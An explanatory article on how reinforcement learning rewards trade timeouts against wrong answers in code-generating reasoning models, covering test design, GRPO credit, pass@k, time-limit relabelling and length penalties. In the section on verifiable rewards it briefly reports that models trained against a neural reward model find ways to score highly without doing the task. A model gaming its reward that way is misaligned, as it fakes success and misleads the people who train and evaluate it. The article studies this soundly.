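# Timeouts and wrong answers in code-generating reasoning models: how reinforcement learning trades one for the other

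## How generated programs are judged and how models are trained on the verdicts

A code-generating reasoning model is a language model that reads a programming problem, writes out its thinking, and then writes a program. On hard problems the program often fails, either by printing a wrong answer or by running so long that the judging software stops it. Reinforcement learning, usually the last stage of training, changes how often each failure happens, and it can do so even when the share of problems the model solves hardly changes.

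Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiments on this in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. They trained many models from the same starting weights and varied only which tests the reward counted. They used competitive programming problems, where a computer can check both a program's answers and its running time.

### Problems, tests and limits

A competitive-programming problem has a short statement, bounds on input size, a few worked examples, and limits on running time (typically a few seconds) and memory. The contestant submits a program, and the contest site runs it on a set of tests, most of which the contestant never sees. Each test is an input with its expected output. Only a program that passes every test counts as a solution.

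One example problem is to find the smallest difference between any two of n whole numbers, where n can be as large as 200,000. The obvious program compares every number with every other, which takes about n² steps, or 4 × 10^10 for the largest input. A compiled program runs between a hundred million and a billion such steps a second, so this one needs at least 40 seconds and perhaps several minutes, far longer than a two-second limit allows.

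A better program sorts the numbers first. The two closest numbers are then next to each other, so a single pass along the list finds them. Sorting takes about n log₂ n steps, or roughly 200,000 × 17.6 = 3.5 million, and the pass adds another 200,000. The program finishes in a few hundredths of a second.

Both programs would print the right number if left to run. Now give them an input with n = 100. The first takes 10,000 steps, the second fewer than 1,000, and both finish in about a tenth of a millisecond or less. However many inputs of this size a test suite contains, it passes both programs. Only a large input separates them. (Memory works the same way. A program that stored the difference for every pair would need 4 × 10^10 table entries, or 160 gigabytes at four bytes each, where contests usually allow a few hundred megabytes. At n = 100 the table takes 40 kilobytes.)

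This matters for training because most contest sites don't publish their tests, so anyone training a model on the problems has to create new tests. A common method is to have a language model write the test inputs directly, but these inputs are always small because no model can write out a graph with a million vertices. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model write two programs for each problem, a generator that can produce inputs of any size and a checker that tests whether those inputs obey the problem's bounds. Their dataset, CodeContestsPlus, has 11,690 problems, with about 25 tests each in its smallest version. Zheng and colleagues train on that version in their main experiments.

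Zheng and colleagues evaluate their models on a different collection, *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), which contains contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, sorted into easy, medium and hard. It records each problem's release date so that testers can choose problems newer than a model's training data. Zheng and colleagues use the problems from August 2024 to the start of February 2025, 123 of which are hard.

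Zheng and colleagues judge a program by running the problem's tests in order from small inputs to large and stopping at the first failure. Each attempt then gets exactly one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What happened | In the example above |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The program passed every test | It sorts, then compares neighbours |
| Resource-limit failure ("timeout") | The program exceeded the time or memory limit after passing all earlier tests | It compares all pairs |
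| Correctness failure ("wrong answer") | The program gave a wrong answer or crashed within its limits | It compares neighbours but forgets to sort |
| Format error | The model's output contains no program that can run | The model was still reasoning when it reached its output limit |

A timeout does not prove that the program would have been right with more time, since a bug may sit behind the slowness.

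### Imitation first, then rewards

Unlike an ordinary code generator, a reasoning model writes out its thinking before the program. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a widely used reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training template that requires the model to put its thinking between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The thinking can run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). The judge runs only the program at the end, and the length of the thinking does not affect how fast that program runs.

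A reasoning model often chooses its algorithm in the text it writes before its final answer. *CWM* (2025), from Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, describes a 32-billion-parameter model and prints one of its solutions to a problem about repeated letters in a string. The model writes a program and tries it on a handful of short strings. It then reasons that the running time grows in proportion to the input's length, and concludes that the program should handle a million characters. Trying short strings could not have shown this, so the model had to work it out, and it could have made a mistake on a harder problem.

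Models learn to produce such text in two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate finished responses to problems, reasoning included. It adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that each next token of the response becomes more probable. The CWM team used 100 billion tokens for this stage, and Zheng and colleagues started their larger runs from the resulting model, CWM-SFT. For a smaller model, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on public collections of coding and maths reasoning. They chose starting models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning so that the effects of an earlier round would not mix with those of their own.

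In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of learning from finished responses. A reward scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. Earlier, the scores came from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a verification function and introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". For a programming problem, verification means running the program on tests, with no human or model judging it. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a practical reason to prefer verification: in large-scale training, models tend to find ways to get high scores from a neural reward model without doing the task.

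The usual form of the reward for a program y is binary:

R(y) = 1 if y passes every test, and R(y) = 0 otherwise.

A program must pass every test to be rewarded, so one that fails the last of 25 tests receives the same reward as one that fails the first. Timeouts and wrong answers are also treated alike. The reward depends only on the tests in the suite, so if they all use small inputs, the all-pairs program receives the same reward as the sorting program.

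### Credit within a group

A reward of 1 means more on a hard problem than on an easy one, so training needs a baseline to compare it with. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't use this second network. Instead, the model attempts the same problem several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Most work in this area now uses GRPO or a variant.

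Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, the number that Zheng and colleagues use, and 4 of them pass. The average reward is 4/16 = 0.25. In the simplest version of the method, the credit for an attempt (the literature calls it the "advantage") is its reward minus that average:

- each passing attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75;
- each failing attempt gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the four passing attempts and lowers that of the tokens in the other twelve, in proportion to each attempt's credit. A success gets more credit when it is rarer, so if only one attempt had passed, it would have received +0.94 and each failure −0.06.

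Every token in an attempt receives the same credit, so the method cannot single out the sentence in which the model decided to sort. All twelve failed attempts also get −0.25, whether they timed out or gave a wrong answer. Which kind of failure becomes rarer presumably depends on what the passing attempts have in common.

If all 16 attempts fail, the average is 0 and each attempt gets 0 − 0 = 0. The weights do not move on account of this problem, even if some of the programs were nearly right and others were nonsense. The same happens when all 16 pass, since 1 − 1 is also 0. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent and give its probability. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, a group of 16 is silent with probability

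p^16 + (1 − p)^16.

That comes to 1% for p = 0.25, 44% for p = 0.05 and 85% for p = 0.01. The hardest problems therefore teach the model little, because it so rarely solves one. On a collection of 215,608 maths problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of silent groups at 44% for groups of eight. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same difficulty with programs, where a reward for passing all tests gives no signal on the problems the model most needs to learn. The training system DAPO (*DAPO*, 2025) discards silent groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones. Zheng and colleagues also skip silent groups.

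The original GRPO then divides each credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much the attempts' results vary. With k passes among G attempts, the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G, so for 4 passes in 16 attempts it is 0.43, and the credits become +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this division gives extra weight to problems that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. It proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division and also removes a bias related to response length. Zheng and colleagues train with Dr. GRPO.

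Using Dr. GRPO gives problems the model rarely solves less weight in these experiments than they would have under GRPO. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the update from one problem is proportional to σ under GRPO and to σ² under Dr. GRPO, when the contrast between passing and failing attempts is held equal. Under GRPO, a problem that the model solves once in 16 attempts therefore carries about 48% of the weight of one that it solves 8 times, compared with about 23% under Dr. GRPO.

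### Checkpoints and scores

Each training step changes the model's weights slightly. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment, and the RL endpoint is the checkpoint at the end of a reinforcement learning run. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the final runs of the 32-billion-parameter model last 4,000 or 8,000 steps, and each run takes 16 to 44 hours on 256 graphics processors. If two runs share a starting model, a problem set and all settings except the reward, any difference between their endpoints comes from the reward or from chance.

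The standard way to compare endpoints is the solve rate, the share of attempts that pass every test. Papers usually write it as pass@1. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. To estimate it, testers draw n programs for each problem, at least as many as k, count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k contains only failures. If 2 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Li and colleagues note that the more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives estimates that are systematically too low. Here it would give 67%.

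Two models with the same solve rate can differ in how many problems they solve when given several attempts at each. On a benchmark of two problems, for example, one model might always solve the first and never the second, while another solves each half the time. Both have a solve rate of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first model still solves 50% of the problems, while the second solves 99.9% on average.

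Nearly equal solve rates also occur in practice. Zheng and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model with a reward that counted only small tests, and trained it again from the same start with a reward that counted all of them. They ran each version three times with different random seeds. After 6,000 steps, the average solve rates on LiveCodeBench were 61.7% and 61.6%. More than a third of the attempts failed in both cases, but the solve rate doesn't show how they failed or on which problems, so the trained models could still differ in both respects.

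## What counts as a timeout and what counts as a wrong answer

A program can be both slow and wrong, but each attempt gets only one of the four verdicts. Zheng and colleagues stop at the first failed test, so the verdict depends on which fault appears first.

Suppose the all-pairs program for the smallest difference also has a bug that makes it skip pairs of equal numbers. If a list contains a repeated number, the right answer is 0, but the program prints something larger. It is also too slow for large inputs. Here is its verdict under two test suites, with a two-second limit.

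| Test | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| n = 5 | No repeats: passes | No repeats: passes |
| n = 100 | One repeat: wrong answer, judging stops | No repeats: passes |
| n = 200,000 | Not run | Several repeats: exceeds the time limit |
| Verdict | Correctness failure | Resource-limit failure |

The program is the same in both columns. Because small tests run first, a program that is both buggy and too slow counts as a timeout only if the small tests miss the bug. If the large tests ran first, it would count as a timeout under both suites.

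The shares of the four verdicts always add up to 100%, so if a model's solve rate and format errors stay the same, wrong answers must rise by as much as timeouts fall, whatever the cause. This arithmetic doesn't explain why the solve rate stays flat when timeouts fall.

Hidden bugs could be the explanation. If training makes a model's programs faster but leaves their bugs unchanged, programs like the one in suite B would finish the large test and print a wrong answer. Wrong answers would become more common even though the model made no more mistakes than before. Zheng and colleagues reran the slow programs to find out how many timeouts hide a bug.

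### A hundred times the time limit

Every timed-out program from 18 trained models was re-run with 100 times the original time limit. The models worked in three settings, with six models in each. In pure reasoning, the model thinks and then writes its program. With tool use, it can run Python code while it thinks. In agentic coding, it works in a terminal where it can create files and run commands. Within each setting, the models differed in how large an input the training reward tested.

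The table pools the results for all 2,187 programs, using counts worked out from the percentages that Zheng and colleagues give for each model.

| Outcome with 100 times the time | Programs | Share | Range across the 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 652 | 30% | 16–40% |
| Gave a wrong answer | 86 | 4% | 1–11% |
| Ran out of memory | 187 | 9% | 5–14% |
| Still timed out | 1,161 | 53% | 42–68% |
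| Other errors | 101 | 5% | 1–8% |

About half of the programs still timed out, which is plausible given how slow some programs are. For a problem with a two-second limit, the extended limit is 200 seconds. The all-pairs program needs between 40 and 400 seconds for 200,000 numbers, so it might not finish. A program that tries every subset of 60 items needs about 10^18 steps, which takes over 30 years at a billion steps a second.

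The original verdict concealed a fault in the programs that ran out of memory. When a program would eventually break both the time and memory limits, the judging software reports whichever one it breaks first. For example, a search that stores one four-byte entry every thousand steps would reach a 256-megabyte memory limit after about 64 billion steps, or roughly a minute at a billion steps a second. A two-second time limit stops it long before that, so the software records a timeout. Zheng and colleagues found such programs building large lookup tables or storing whole search trees.

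This does not affect their own categories, since their resource-limit failures include both time and memory, but it matters to anyone who reads "timeout" as "would be right if it had longer", or who designs a reward around running time alone. In general, the only way to tell which limit a slow program would eventually exceed is to run it to the end.

That left 1,449 programs that had neither passed nor given a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, whether each one was logically right but naive, or contained a bug. They asked several times per program, took the majority vote, and reviewed disagreements by hand. Counting both steps, they relabelled between 5% and 32% of each model's timeouts as correctness failures, or 379 programs (17%) across all 18 models. They relabelled none as correct, because a program that needs 100 times the time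 limit still fails the problem.

### Why the order of the models survived

The gap between the models trained with the loosest and strictest rewards was larger than the corrections. In agentic coding, the six models had 139, 131, 114, 89, 80 and 69 timeouts, ordered from the loosest reward to the strictest. After relabelling, they had 111, 95, 83, 72, 62 and 47. About two thirds of the loosest model's timeouts would have had to hide bugs to bring it level with the strictest, but the re-check found bugs in only 20% of them. The strictest model had the highest share of timeouts that hid bugs, 32%, so relabelling widened the relative gap.

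The wrong answers barely shift relative to each other either. Relabelling adds 28 to the loosest model's count and 22 to the strictest's.

The order is slightly less tidy in the other two settings, because in each of them two neighbouring models that had been fairly close swap places by a single program. The loosest reward still leads to more timeouts than the strictest. In pure reasoning, timeouts go from 153 to 126 with the loosest reward and from 104 to 83 with the strictest. With tool use, they go from 140 to 133 and from 89 to 69.

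How much to trust this result depends on the model judge, which decided two thirds of the cases. To leave the judge out, we can count only the slow programs that passed every test when given more time. The loosest model has 37 of these and the strictest has 19 in agentic coding, and they have 57 and 36 in pure reasoning. With tool use they have 31 and 32, so the difference disappears.

With tool use, the number of programs that time out even with the extended limit falls from 81 to 37, so the strict reward seems to have removed mainly extremely slow programs. The judge's verdicts are the only evidence of whether those programs were logically correct. If the judge systematically missed bugs in very slow code, the tool-use result would look cleaner than it is.

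### Whether LiveCodeBench's tests are large enough

All of this takes the benchmark's tests as given. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that LiveCodeBench's tests are too small and quick to measure timeouts reliably. Four of the five authors also worked on the experiments above. The paper reports that changing the time limit per test makes little difference to the results. For LiveCodeBench, the researchers prefer to compare two programs by their total running time over all of a problem's tests.

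If a good program takes 0.02 seconds on a test and a poor one takes 0.05, both pass whether the limit is one second or five. Over 40 such tests the totals are 0.8 and 2 seconds, a measurable difference. Chambon and colleagues report that the original tests in another collection, DeepMind's CodeContests, take 0.088 seconds on average and that 99% finish within 0.463 seconds. LiveCodeBench's times may be different, but on tests like those in CodeContests, very few programs would reach a time limit of several seconds.

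The objection does undermine the absolute numbers, because a program with a poor algorithm can pass every LiveCodeBench test and count as correct. The benchmark therefore probably undercounts slow programs and overstates the solve rate under full contest tests. It also can't support fine distinctions, such as a claim that one model's programs would finish within one second and another's only within two.

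It is less of a problem for the comparison between models trained with different rewards. All the models faced the same tests, and most of the programs that timed out were far over the limit. Seven in ten still failed to pass when given 100 times as long. Ordinary timing noise, such as a busy machine slowing a program somewhat, cannot explain those failures. It could explain some of the other three in ten, because Zheng and colleagues do not report how far over the limit those programs ran.

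Undercounting slow programs also probably makes the reported effect look smaller than it is. If the tests miss a fixed share of slow programs, they miss more from the models that write more of them, so the measured gap between models is too small. This would be wrong only if the missed programs came disproportionately from the strictly trained models, and neither paper gives evidence of that.

### Failure mixes of public models

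Several groups have measured how public models fail. OJBench and LiveCodeBench Pro, both from 2025, tested models on contest problems of this kind, but newer models have replaced the ones they covered. Three studies from 2026 report very different results.

The largest study, *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026), graded 1,348,290 test cases from 12 models. Its benchmark pairs problems that have a known fast algorithm with close relatives that are NP-complete, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on all inputs. In one pair, the first problem asks for a colouring of a network with two colours and the second asks for one with three. On the problems with fast algorithms, 47% of failed cases were wrong answers, 30% were timeouts and 23% were crashes. On the NP-complete problems, 33% were wrong answers, 23% were timeouts and 44% were crashes.

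NP-complete problems produced a smaller share of timeouts, although one might expect more. Raising the time limit from one second to ten increased the average solve rate on them only from 28.5% to 31.9%. Most programs for these problems were wrong or broken, and few were correct but slow.

The high share of crashes is an estimate. The grading software for the NP-complete problems recorded crashes as wrong answers, so Sayeedi and colleagues estimated the split by re-running 300 failed cases. Nearly half of the crashes came from code that Python could not parse, because the output broke off early or contained stray prose. Under the four verdicts used here, those would presumably be format errors. Format errors would then make up about a fifth of the failures on NP-complete problems, and correctness failures a little under 60%.

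They also count test cases, while Zheng and colleagues count programs. Counting by test case gives broken programs more weight than slow ones, because a program that Python cannot parse fails all of its test cases, while a slow program may fail only the largest few.

The share of failures that were timeouts varied widely among the models in the study. On the problems with fast algorithms, timeouts made up 4% of failed cases for Gemini-3.8-Flash and 70% for Gemma-3-12B, both from Google. Comparing how often models time out also requires knowing how often they fail. Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-4-Scout timed out on similar shares of all test cases, 1.6% and 1.7%, although timeouts were 13% of the Qwen model's failures and only 3% of Llama-4-Scout's. The shares of failures differ because the Qwen model failed only 12% of its cases, while Llama-4-Scout failed 51%.

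In a second study, *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) kept the models and tests fixed and changed only the prompt. They gave ten models 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces and ran the models' Rust programs with a limit of one second per test. Timeouts were negligible when the models worked from the ordinary problem description. When the prompt also included a formal specification (a logical statement of what the output must satisfy), Claude Opus 4.7 timed out on 42 problems (22% of its failures) and GPT-5.5 on 24 (15%).

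Their explanation is that models turn phrases in specifications, such as "for all i and j", directly into loops over every i and j. For the smallest-difference problem, a specification would require that no two numbers lie closer together than the answer. Translating that directly into code produces the all-pairs program. The same model can therefore have almost no timeouts or a fair number, depending on how the problem is stated.

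The third study, *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (Jha and Jha, 2026), found almost no timeouts. Jha and Jha tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 Codeforces problems and asked for a written plan before the code. The two models failed 314 times in total, with 263 wrong answers, 37 programs that did not compile, 13 crashes and one timeout. Jha and Jha conclude that the bottleneck is correct reasoning, not speed.

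Their tests cannot support the part about speed. They ran each program on at most three public test cases, which in contests are usually small examples, and the all-pairs program would pass them. When a program fails several tests, they record the most severe verdict, and they rank a timeout as more severe than a wrong answer, so their labelling even favours timeouts. Recording one timeout under this rule mostly reflects how light the tests were, as they partly concede.

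| Study | Language and time limit | Tests | Timeouts among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sayeedi and colleagues, problems with fast algorithms | Python, 2 s | Small, edge and worst cases | 30% of failed test cases |
| Sayeedi and colleagues, NP-complete problems | Python, 1 to 10 s | Small, edge and worst cases | 23% of failed test cases |
| Xie and colleagues, plain description | Rust, 1 s | About 270 per problem (median) | Negligible |
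| Xie and colleagues, specification added | Rust, 1 s | The same | 15% for GPT-5.5, 22% for Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Jha and Jha | Python, 5 s | At most 3 per problem | 1 of 314 failed programs |

The last column isn't a fair comparison of models, because the rows differ in nearly everything else too. For example, the all-pairs method takes 25 million steps on a list of 5,000 numbers. In Rust, that takes a quarter of a second or less, well within a one-second limit. Python manages perhaps ten million simple steps a second, so it needs about 2.5 seconds, which would time out under the two-second limit that Sayeedi and colleagues use but pass under the five-second limit that Jha and Jha allow. If the largest test had 100 numbers, the method would pass under all of these limits in either language.

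The share of failures that are timeouts depends just as much on the choice of problems. In the NP-complete half of Sayeedi and colleagues' benchmark, with the same 12 models, timeouts range from 0.6% of failures on one problem family to 47% on another.

Comparisons within a single study avoid most of this. Gemini-3.8-Flash and Gemma-3-12B ran on the same tests in the same language, so the difference between 4% and 70% comes from the models. But they differ in size, age, training data and every stage of training, and failure counts can't show which of these differences made one of them write slower programs.

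## Slow programs and long reasoning are different things

Models also differ in how long they reason before writing a program, which is easy to confuse with how long the program runs. People call both "speed". They also use "timeout" both when the judging software stops a program that exceeds its time limit and when the software running the model stops a response that reaches its token limit, often before the model has written any program.

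Here, "timeout" still means only that a program ran too long. A response that stops before it contains a program is an unfinished answer, which is a kind of format error.

A model that writes 16,000 tokens at 30 tokens a second takes about nine minutes to answer, but its program may finish in a few hundredths of a second. Short or long reasoning can lead to a fast or a slow program, as in these four attempts at the smallest-difference problem.

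| | Fast program | Slow program |
|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | The model recalls that sorting puts the closest numbers side by side. Verdict: correct | The model writes the all-pairs loop straight away. Verdict: timeout |
| Long reasoning | The model starts from the all-pairs loop, works out that it needs 4 × 10^10 steps, and eventually thinks of sorting. Verdict: correct | The model checks the all-pairs loop at length for repeated and negative numbers but never estimates its running time. Verdict: timeout |

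Both slow programs time out, so the number of timeouts doesn't show how long the model reasoned. If the model in the lower left cell had reached its token limit before it found the sorting approach, its answer would have been unfinished.

### Whether faster programs take longer reasoning

A model can still notice while reasoning that an algorithm is too slow. In the tool-use setting, Zheng and colleagues gave their models a tool that runs a program on a large input and reports the running time. One might therefore expect a model that learns to write faster programs to reason for longer.

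Chambon and colleagues did not find this when they trained some models with a reward for running time and others for correctness alone. By the end of training, both groups wrote about 9,000 tokens on easy problems and about 16,000 on hard ones. These are averages, so the reward for running time could still have lengthened reasoning on some problems and shortened it on others. The averages also don't show that a model could reason much less and still find the fast algorithm.

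Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, that controls how much the model reasons. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) varied this setting on a task where the score depended largely on the speed of the finished software. An AI agent, a model that works in many steps with tools, had 12 hours to build a system that serves a large language model to users. The agent's score was the system's simulated income per hour of graphics-processor time, so a system that completed more requests earned more.

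With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the system earned $11.07 at medium effort, $7.31 at high effort and $11.52 at maximum effort. A standard system built by people earned $8.18. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol earned more than that only at maximum effort ($9.70), and earned between $1.55 and $6.29 at the four lower levels.

The effort setting changed how much Opus 5.5 reasoned, from 477 tokens per step at low effort to 722 at extra-high. But its income at the four lower levels rose with the hours it worked before stopping, which were 3.8 at low effort, 7.2 at high, 9.4 at medium and 10.9 at extra-high. Zhou and colleagues also attribute the differences to design choices. For example, the medium-effort run used speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens ahead and checks them together, but the high-effort run did not. Each figure comes from a single run, so the poor result at high effort may be chance.

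### What a token limit does in training

Zheng and colleagues limit each attempt to 32,768 tokens in pure reasoning, 61,440 in agentic coding and 65,536 with tool use. An attempt that reaches the limit without producing a program gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer or a timeout.

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts pass, 5 are unfinished and 7 contain programs that fail. All 12 failures get a credit of −0.25, so an unfinished answer is penalized no more than a wrong one. But an unfinished answer has no chance of passing, so a model close to its limit does better on average if it submits any program that might pass. A brute-force program is often the quickest to write. Zheng and colleagues saw a large share of unfinished answers only when they extrapolated the weights far beyond the trained models.

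Training also has to combine the credit of attempts with different lengths. The original GRPO divides each attempt's credit by its number of tokens. If an attempt has credit A and L tokens, each token gets A/L, and the total is A regardless of length. For the same A, each token in a failed attempt of 8,192 tokens gets four times the penalty of a token in a failed attempt of 32,768. Dr. GRPO removes this length bias, which discourages long failures too weakly and gives long successes too little credit per token.

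Chambon and colleagues divide by a fixed length instead, N = 32,768. Each token gets A/N, and the whole attempt gets

A × L/N.

With a credit of −0.25, the failed attempt of 8,192 tokens now gets −0.0625 in total, and the one of 32,768 tokens gets −0.25, four times the penalty. The total reward for a successful attempt also grows in proportion to its length, so the rule does not simply favour short answers. Chambon and colleagues chose it because rewards for fast programs are rare, and a model can otherwise drift into endless incorrect reasoning.

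Dividing by a fixed length creates an imbalance if failed attempts are longer than successful ones. Suppose four attempts pass at 8,000 tokens each and twelve fail at 16,000 each. With the ordinary average reward of 0.25 as the baseline, the upward push is 4 × 8,000 × 0.75 = 24,000 and the downward push is 12 × 16,000 × 0.25 = 48,000, before dividing by N. Chambon and colleagues correct this by weighting each attempt's reward by its token count when computing the average. The baseline becomes 32,000/224,000 = 0.143, and both pushes are about 27,400.

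Another option is to leave unfinished answers out of the update, so that the model isn't penalized for running out of tokens. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, tested this on small Qwen 3 models that write code. When they left out every unfinished answer, responses quickly grew towards the limit, and the solve rate rose fast and then fell. When they left out only 30% of them, and none that ended in repetition, responses grew about as fast, but training was more stable.

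A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with their full method, which also changes other parts of training, had a solve rate of 23.3% on a newer version of LiveCodeBench with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. Doubling the limit raised the solve rate to 24.0%. A model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 19.3% at both limits, so it either rarely needed the extra tokens or failed even when it had them.

Li, Huang and colleagues also found that Qwen 3 models write increasingly long responses as they train on code, while Qwen 2.5 models' responses stay the same length or get shorter. So whether reinforcement learning lengthens reasoning depends partly on the starting model. Chambon and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 models and CWM in their comparison, and other models might have given different results.

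### Penalties for length

A length penalty lowers the reward of a long response even when the response fits within the limit. In its simplest form, the reward is

R(y) = C(y) − λ × L/L_max,

where C(y) is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails, L_max is the token limit, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.2, a passing attempt that uses a quarter of the limit gets 0.95, and one that uses all of it gets 0.80.

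This formula has a side effect when all 16 attempts at a hard problem fail. The model would learn nothing from the binary reward alone, but the penalty makes scores differ by length. If eight of the failures use a quarter of the limit and the other eight use all of it, their rewards are −0.05 and −0.20. The average is −0.125, so the short failures get a credit of +0.075. Training then makes them more probable, and the model learns to stop reasoning early on the problems where it may most need to reason.

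The reward in *More* (2026), a training method for agents, partly avoids this. It penalises overlong responses whether right or wrong, but gives short responses credit for brevity only if they are correct. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) describes a length penalty for software-engineering agents that applies separately to each turn except the last and reaches its maximum above 2,048 tokens. An agent can therefore take many turns over a task without a length penalty, as long as each turn is short.

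A model can also learn nothing from a single length budget for all problems. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), correct answers to maths problems averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. With one budget for everything, all eight attempts fell on the same side of it and got the same reward on about 52% of 3,000 problems. When each problem had its own budget, based on the lengths of its correct answers, the share fell to about 1%. In actual training, a simple penalty with one budget shortened answers on a set of competition problems by 5.9%, from 6,280 tokens to 5,911, and accuracy went from 81.3% to 80.3%.

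Stronger pressure to shorten reasoning can reduce accuracy more. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports accuracy, length and unfinished answers for a model trained on decision questions with different length penalties. With a budget of 512 tokens, reasoning became about half as long and accuracy was 52.9%. With no penalty, accuracy rose to 61.7%, but reasoning was 40% longer and about a third of the answers were unfinished at the limit of 4,096 tokens. With a budget of 3,072 tokens, about a tenth of the answers were unfinished. The most accurate model here also failed to finish more often, so a low share of unfinished answers does not show that a model is better.

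*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that in mathematics, rewarding short reasoning shortened a small model's responses at every level of difficulty, but the effect on accuracy varied. On questions the model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest at a moderate response length. In longer responses, the model sometimes abandoned a correct approach.

### Models that do not finish

The share of unfinished answers can vary as much between models as the share of timeouts does. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), three models from spring 2026 each attempted 100 research-level maths questions 20 times.

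| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 17% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 50% | 35% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had fairly similar solve rates, but Gemini mostly failed by giving no answer and Claude mostly by giving a wrong one. In an earlier round, Stump and colleagues set Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro below their highest effort levels because they ran out of time too often at the highest level. Newer models have since overtaken all three on these questions.

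Another task in Singularity-Bench shows how a model can come to regularly leave its answers unfinished. Each agent had 12 hours to continue training a language model with 1 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues then gave every resulting model the same five hours of reinforcement learning on maths, science and programming, and tested it on all three. Responses were limited to 16,384 tokens in training and in the tests, and an unfinished answer scored zero.

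One of the resulting models left 78% of its answers unfinished on AMC, a set of maths competition problems, and 79% on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks. The agent, running Kimi K3, had trained the model on long examples of reasoning, but the model learned to imitate the reasoning without learning to finish it. The model's average score over the three tests was 0.051, compared with 0.095 for the original model after the same reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues found several causes for this failure among the weakest models. Some agents had cut the examples into pieces, and some had replaced the answer with an end marker.

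Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol removed the reasoning from their examples and trained on short final answers. This avoided unfinished answers, and the average scores were 0.201 and 0.178. But without reasoning, the models solved only 9% to 11% of the AMC problems.

Claude Opus 5.5 kept the full reasoning and trained its model to finish it. Every training example ended with an answer in the format the tests required, and the agent chose whichever of two versions of the model finished more often within the limit. The resulting model solved 28.6% of the AMC problems and 43.3% of the HumanEval+ tasks, with an average score of 0.319.

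The harm from dropping the reasoning is clear in mathematics but less clear in programming. Opus 5's average and AMC score imply that its model solved between about 21% and 43% of the HumanEval+ tasks, depending on its science score. The agents also chose different training data, so the reasoning is not the only difference between their models.

Long responses also slow training, because each update has to wait for them. The model that rarely finished got about 90 updates in its five hours, while the two without reasoning got about 200 to 250. But the best model got only 97, so the low number of updates does not explain the poor result.

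### Working against a clock

Token limits are only a rough guide to waiting time, because the same number of tokens takes longer on slower hardware. *Interoception*, Singh's 2026 Stanford course project, tested whether a model can learn to reason within a limit set in seconds. The task was Countdown, an arithmetic search in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Countdown involves no code, so only the speed of the reasoning matters.

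The model, Qwen3-4B, reasoned in pieces of up to 128 tokens. After each piece, the prompt gave the elapsed and remaining time on a simulated clock that advanced about 35 milliseconds per token. Time budgets ranged from 1 to 40 seconds. To test whether the model took longer when it had more time, Singh measured the correlation between its answering time and its budget. A correlation of 1 means answering time rises linearly with the budget, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

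| Reward in training | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correlation with budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15% | 85% | 0% | 0.79 |
| Correctness only | 55% | 3% | 42% | −0.01 |
| Correctness multiplied by timing | 41% | 37% | 22% | 0.16 |
| Correctness plus 0.15 × timing | 50% | 8% | 42% | −0.06 |
| Correctness plus 0.30 × timing | 17% | 83% | 0% | 0.90 |

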